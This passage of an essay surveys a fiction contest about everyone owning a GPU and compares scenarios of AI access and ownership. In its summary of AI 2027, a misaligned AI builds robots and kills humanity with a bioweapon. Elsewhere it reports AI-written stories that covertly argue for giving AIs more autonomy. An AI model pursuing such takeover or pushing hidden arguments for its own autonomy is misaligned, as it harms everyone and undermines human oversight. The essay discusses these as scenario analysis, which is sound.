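The GPU World contest offered $100,000 for stories and essays about machines that people can already use, whereas most of the novelists discussed above invented machines far beyond anything that existed when they wrote.

Anyone could submit one piece of fiction or nonfiction, 1,000 to 5,000 words long, until 31 October 2026. First prize is $40,000, second $20,000 and third $12,000, and seven other finalists get $4,000 each. The judges are Neal Stephenson, the essayist Gwern Branwen and the investor Matt Huang. Pre-screeners choose the ten finalists, who all win money, and the judges read only those ten entries to decide how much each gets.

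Entrants may use AI, but the organisers discourage it and ask people to disclose it. They warn that the flaws of AI writing are especially obvious to someone who reads many examples together. Branwen noticed a pattern across the stories in another contest, for fiction written by AI. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, networked quotes his finding that many of the stories were hidden allegories about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges hadn't noticed, which would be a problem in a contest about who should have the world's compute.

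The organisers promised to announce the winners in December. As of 5 December they apparently had not, and no entrant seems to have published an entry, so it is too early to say how writers interpreted the premise.

### The backers and a GPU for each customer

Two companies support the contest. One is Paradigm, an investment firm that Huang co-founded and that is best known for backing cryptocurrency companies. It also does research, helps start companies and runs technical competitions. Paradigm's *About the NanoWorld Speedrun* describes a competition in which entrants race to train an AI model that simulates a simple video game.

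The other backer, Guardian Angel Intelligence, is Branwen's own startup. *Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026) proposes training a separate language model for each user until it imitates that person's personality, values and tastes. An ordinary chatbot has fixed parameters and learns nothing permanent from corrections, but a guardian angel would keep adjusting its parameters as it worked. When it could not reliably predict what its user would want, it would ask and learn from the answer. Several slightly different copies could run side by side, and disagreement between them would show when a question was worth asking.

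Branwen estimates that learning on the fly takes at least three times as much compute as just running a model, and that using three copies would take more than six times as much. He tells designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. The first customers would be people such as executives and researchers, for whom the company could afford "a single GPU dedicated to each principal" (user). Cheaper versions for everyone else would follow.

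The contest is about a world in which everyone could have the luxury version of a judge's product. At $1,000 a month each, guardian angels for all 8.2 billion people would cost $98 trillion a year, about four fifths of world output. If compute made up the whole price and its performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, the same service would cost about $29 a month per person at the start of 2040.

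Branwen's plan also gives a technical reason for each person to want a whole GPU. If Lucía's model has different parameters from Ernesto's, a chip can't read one set of parameters to serve both, so a data centre loses much of the saving from shared use. This reason doesn't apply to people who only want an ordinary chatbot.

Ernesto, who had little use for a billion tokens, might still want a guardian angel. Branwen began to worry about scams when he learned that his great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle phone calls and had her daughter screen them. He fears that within a few years AI-written scams will make everyone that vulnerable. A model with detailed information about its user could screen his messages and, when idle, work out better questions to ask him. It is much less clear that these extra questions would be worth the electricity.

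Branwen would rather keep guardian angels in data centres than at home, even though he cares a great deal about privacy. Homes have limited electricity, unreliable internet and a risk of theft, and most people don't want to maintain a server. He prefers tamper-proof machines whose encryption keeps the operator from reading anything, though the operator could still switch them off.

His own goal is to write a hundred times as much as he does now without losing quality, which would mean one to three good pieces a day instead of less than one a month. He admits that readers wouldn't want to read them all. If every writer did the same, the average piece would have a hundredth as many readers, because equal compute wouldn't give people more time to read.

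### Why the freeze helps a writer

Writers who depict superintelligence have to guess what something much cleverer than they are would do. If it can do anything, they also struggle to explain why their characters still have problems. Freezing AI at the level of September 2026 removes both difficulties. A writer who wants an agent to find a mistake in Maria's lease can give a lease to Fable and see what it does.

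The organisers call this future "mundane" and ask about schools, medicine, social media, poor countries and surveillance. A writer tackling surveillance could start by estimating how much compute it would take. People say about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens. On the earlier estimates, one B300 can process about 1,100 tokens a second, so in a day it could process everything 4,500 people say. Uruguay's government would need about 760 B300s to cover its 3.4 million people, plus some more compute to turn the speech into text. Giving every Uruguayan a B300 would not prevent this, but a law against the microphones used to record people might.

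The premise leaves out why AI stopped improving, which affects whether anyone has to police the chips. If researchers ran into a technical limit, nobody has to enforce anything, and people can do what they like with their chips. But if governments banned further progress, somebody has to watch what people do with eight billion B300s, since a million owners could pool theirs and train a new model within days. A story set after a ban would therefore have to include inspectors with the power to look inside anyone's share and shut it down.

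The organisers also say nothing about robots, so an entrant may assume either that robots remain clumsy or that factories make billions of them to run on 2026 models. The second assumption would produce a much less mundane world.

Branwen probably doesn't expect a freeze. He writes that AI systems that can improve themselves may not be far off, and he designs guardian angels to survive upgrades to the underlying model. The premise is more useful for separating the effects of abundance from those of greater intelligence than for forecasting.

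### Phones for everyone

Some readers of the contest announcement were sceptical. One recalled that people used to ask what would happen when everyone had the internet and a computer in their pocket, and said that not much had changed. On this view, wider access to GPUs won't spread power either, because those who have power will use the technology to keep knowledge scarce.

Mobile phones did make some poor sellers and buyers better off. The economist Robert Jensen studied fishermen in Kerala, India, who used their new phones to find out which market was short of fish before they landed. Their profits rose by about 8%, and customers paid about 4% less.

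But the phones didn't give the fishermen any control over the phone network or any more votes. A phone also doesn't give a fisherman much of an advantage over rivals who have one too. The sceptical reader is probably right about power, even though cheap technology has made billions of people better off. Deliberate scarcity would be harder in GPU World, where anyone could download a model about as good as the best, but companies could still keep their data and customers to themselves.

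Another reader liked the premise because they had discovered in 2024, using a small model on a home computer, that finding all the uses for existing AI would take years even if it never improved again. That is a good reason to expect a lot of change under a frozen frontier, at least at first.

### *AI 2027* and its sequel

In other recent scenarios, AI keeps improving, and who holds the machines matters much more. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, opens with technology that would fit into GPU World. Companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's spending, and the agents check with their users before buying anything.

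The story then splits into two endings. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) recounts one in which a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, ends up with an AI that doesn't share human goals. The AI organises the building of robots at the pace of American bomber production in the Second World War. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon.

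In the other ending, the US government centralises the country's compute and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The lab switches to models whose reasoning people can read, so researchers notice when a model starts to go wrong. They build a superintelligence that obeys a committee. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast about the scenario, the members are the president, some presidential appointees and the company's chief executive, and there is a risk that one person will end up controlling everything.

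Compute in this ending is far from equally shared, and its concentration helps save people because overseers can watch one lab much more closely than a thousand. More democratic control would need the agreement of the few people at the top, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says on the podcast that it is in everybody's interest except theirs.

In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think should happen instead. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox explain, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent AI from improving itself explosively. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would build towards superintelligence slowly.

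Plan A and GPU World both reach their turning point in 2040, but the years before it are very different. Under Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year. After ten doublings it would be about a thousand times as large, so giving someone a B300 might be trivial. Even so, AI could be widespread without being shared equally, and companies would still own the machines.

The arrangement would last only while both governments kept to it. Each could gain by cheating, so inspectors would have to be able to catch it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction, and as the least bad one he knows of.

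### Ten plumbing robots

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), published on his blog No Set Gauge, describes a more gradual decline. AI researchers learn to control their models reasonably well, so humanity survives, but most people lose their economic importance.

In the early 2030s, access to AI is fairly wide. Companies run entirely by AI move to lightly regulated countries and get by with open-source models. This period ends when robots arrive, backed by the American and Chinese governments. Anyone can download a model, but building robots requires factories, metal and energy, and the two superpowers have most of those.

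The part of Laine's story most relevant to equal shares is an American law of 2033 that tries to spread ownership of robots. Robot makers may not sell household services directly. Instead, ordinary Americans can borrow from the government to buy robots and get a licence to operate in one small territory, usually with 30,000 to 150,000 people. Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, might buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out to his neighbours. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts, but Joe is officially a businessman rather than a welfare recipient.

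The law fails because Joe's robots are no better than anyone else's. If many people in Prescott own plumbing robots, competition drives their profits to zero. The only way to make money is to stop the town from licensing more competitors, and people with connections and savings are best at that. Antitrust law usually keeps at least two firms in each line of business. If a territory of 90,000 people had two owners in each of twenty trades, 40 people would own the robot businesses and the rest would be their customers. Marrying into an owner's family becomes a common way to get ahead.

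People who hoped to live by selling their compute could end up in a similar position, because in GPU World one person's tokens would be as good as another's. They would still be better off than Joe in one way, because someone like Lucía can use her tokens in her own work, while Joe's household needs only a limited amount of plumbing.

By 2040 in Laine's scenario, robots do as much work as 4.5 trillion people, about 550 workers for every human being. Governments are reluctant to spend more than 1% of their resources on people, but 1% of the robots' work would still equal more than five workers per person. Laine therefore expects nearly everyone to be materially comfortable within a few more years, despite extreme inequality. Before that, many people suffer terribly. In most developing countries, the robots go to rulers who no longer need their subjects, and some rulers let their subjects starve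 or treat them with great cruelty.

The owners keep their property but have little control over it. AIs make almost every important decision, and the humans at the top mostly watch their wealth grow. One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were truly helpful. Laine's story suggests that even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks, owners who put everything into growth end up with more machines than those who don't, so over time the economy reflects whatever grows fastest rather than what most owners wanted.

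Another reader replied that preserving what people value would cost very little in such a rich economy, so an owner could spend a tiny part of a fortune on it and hardly fall behind. I find this fairly convincing for anyone who starts out with a fortune, but it doesn't help people who own no robots.

Readers also disagreed about who would end up in charge. One expected the AI companies to replace the US government, because they would control the robots. Laine thought politicians were good at recognising threats to their power, and that the habits of a country's leaders would do more to protect ordinary people than a few well-meaning employees at AI companies. He cited the historian Christopher Brown, who argues that many early British opponents of slavery cared less about the slaves' welfare than about Britain's image of itself as a land of liberty. If he is right, the wish to think well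 of themselves helped lead the British to free the slaves, though only after a long time, and it may lead future rulers to treat powerless people decently.

### A weekly allotment

Near Future Laboratory's *‘Right to Access’ AI Debates Continue* is much closer to everyday politics. It is a news article written as design fiction, meaning an invented object or document from a possible future that gives people something concrete to argue about. According to its subheading, constitutional provisions on access to AI now exist, but the people in the article are still arguing over what kind of access is good enough.

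Users get a weekly allotment of compute, measured in microcycles. A fictional McKinsey report finds that they use much of it for games, betting and other passive activities. Somebody suggests that people could barter what they don't use or donate it to charity, much as Altman proposed for his tokens. The model manufacturers' representative still says that AI is a convenience, not a fundamental human right.

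The main complaint is that new models need better hardware than poor communities have, so those communities can't do much with their allotments. A model maker named Edgar Lange wants to help by building a model that fits most human knowledge into 2.5 terabytes and runs on a cheap card from a corner shop. It would be slower and have less personality. In 2026, 2.5 terabytes would fill the memory of nine B300s, so running even this model on a cheap card would take a great deal of progress in hardware.

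Lange is encouraged by a charity auction that gave needy people a petabyte of model access, which would hold only 400 copies of his compressed model. The detail is funny, whether or not the writer intended it, because the unit makes the gift sound larger than it is. A real compute programme could easily advertise itself the same way.

In the accompanying commentary, the Laboratory says the article is neither a prediction nor a hope, and doubts that access to AI will become a constitutional matter. It expects shortages to come partly from the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips. The article covers a single moment, so readers don't learn whether the allotments last.

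### What the writers agree on

The table compares the access that each scenario gives people with who holds the machines.

| Scenario | What most people can use | Who holds the machines | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU World | A frontier model at any hour | Left to the entrant | Left to the entrant |
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Personal assistants, until the AI kills everyone | The AI | Permanently |
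| *AI 2027*, second ending | Whatever the committee allows | A few officials and company leaders | While the committee controls the AI |
| *Plan A* | Widely available AI | Several companies, under a US–Chinese deal | Until 2040, if both sides comply |
| *A History of the Future* | Open models, then services from local robot owners | States and a small elite | On paper, throughout |
| Near Future Laboratory | A weekly allotment, often too small for the best models | Mostly the model manufacturers | Unknown |

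In all the scenarios that specify who holds the hardware, people can use AI long before they have any control over the machines, and many never gain control. Wide ownership doesn't come about by itself. Kokotajlo's team relies on a treaty to spread power, and the Americans in Laine's scenario try a licensing law. The writers mostly leave the big decisions to the United States and China, so Lucía, in Montevideo, could live through any of these futures without anyone asking her opinion.

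This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the writers belong to the same community. One of Laine's readers called his story a worthy successor to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Writers also need something to go wrong, and a story in which everyone gets and keeps a share of compute would be hard to make exciting. The GPU World entries may be better evidence, since they start with compute already shared.

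The writers disagree mostly because they assume different things about AI. In Laine's story, people lose their bargaining power because machines take over their work, which would happen less if AI stayed at its 2026 level. In *AI 2027*, humans can lose control of AI altogether because it becomes much more intelligent than they are. Whether the poor live comfortably depends on growth. Laine's robots multiply so fast that a hundredth of their work is enough for everyone, while the people in Near Future Laboratory's article are still short of chips.

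Whether a rule for spreading power would work depends on how well governments enforce it. Kokotajlo's team imagines two superpowers checking each other's data centres for a decade, while Laine imagines local officials deciding which of their neighbours may own a plumbing robot. Laine's scenario may seem more plausible to readers who have dealt with local government.
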